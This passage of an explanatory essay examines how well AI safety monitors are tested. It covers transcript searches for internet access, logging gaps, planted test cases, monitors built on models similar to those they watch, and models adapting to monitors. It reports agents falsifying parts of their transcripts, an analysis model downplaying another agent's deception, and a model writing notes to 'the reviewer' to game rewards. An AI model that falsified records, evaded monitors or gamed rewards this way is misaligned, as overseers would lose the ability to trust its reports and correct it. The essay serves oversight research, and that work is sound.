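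In the search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent. Reading those at a minute each would take one person about 77 working years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is reassuring, but four successes are a small sample. A search that detects only 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. All four incidents also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually similar.

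Logs can also have gaps. Between May 2025 and April 2026, contractors helping to train Anthropic's models had about 133 million exchanges with them while filters against biological and chemical weapons were not blocking anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the same setting also stopped flags from being recorded. Finding the flagged exchanges afterwards required going back to the raw transcripts. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Agents had also deliberately falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts.

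### Cheap tests and realistic ones

An AI company can create planted test cases much more easily than an army can, because it can write transcripts in which an agent does something harmful. If it writes 1,000 and the monitor flags 900, the monitor's estimated recall is 90 percent, with a margin of error of only about two percentage points.

That margin applies only to the kinds of harmful behaviour the company thought to include in its tests. GovAI recommends making test transcripts resemble plausible real attacks, because the results mean little otherwise. It also recommends reporting the share of tests that reach a person, the share that person escalates, and how long detection takes.

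OpenAI says its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. GovAI objects that this reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Similarly, agreement between two filters reveals little if both perform poorly on camouflage nets.

Real incidents can make tests more realistic. Anthropic has built simulations that draw on incidents involving its own models and on the Hugging Face attack, using details of the attack that OpenAI shared. It used them to study how models behave, but companies could use similar material to test their monitors. These tests would still be limited to incidents already discovered.

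### A monitor much like the system it watches

An AI monitor can resemble the system it monitors, unlike a detector that searches for camouflaged tanks. METR's analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

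METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out. Even if it had not lied, there would still be a problem, because a model that accepts an excuse when acting may also accept it when reading it as a monitor. Using a monitor from another company would probably help, though models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses. METR thought that competent people with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that such an investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available.

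A monitored AI model may also adapt to its monitor. Enemies adapt to military filters too, but they have to work out what a filter looks for. If a company penalises a model during training whenever a monitor flags it, training will favour any behaviour that goes unflagged, harmless or not, even if the model has no intent to deceive. When Anthropic added a new classifier to its higher-risk training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion.

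Models can also pick up habits aimed at reviewers without being asked to. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks with no mention of one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its rewards, discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

When a model adapts to its monitor, the monitor's statistics become hard to interpret. If the number of flags falls by half, the model may be misbehaving less often, or it may be misbehaving in ways the monitor no longer detects. Testing the monitor on old transcripts may not show which, because they contain the old behaviour. The company would need a check that was not used in training, such as a different monitor or people reading unflagged transcripts.
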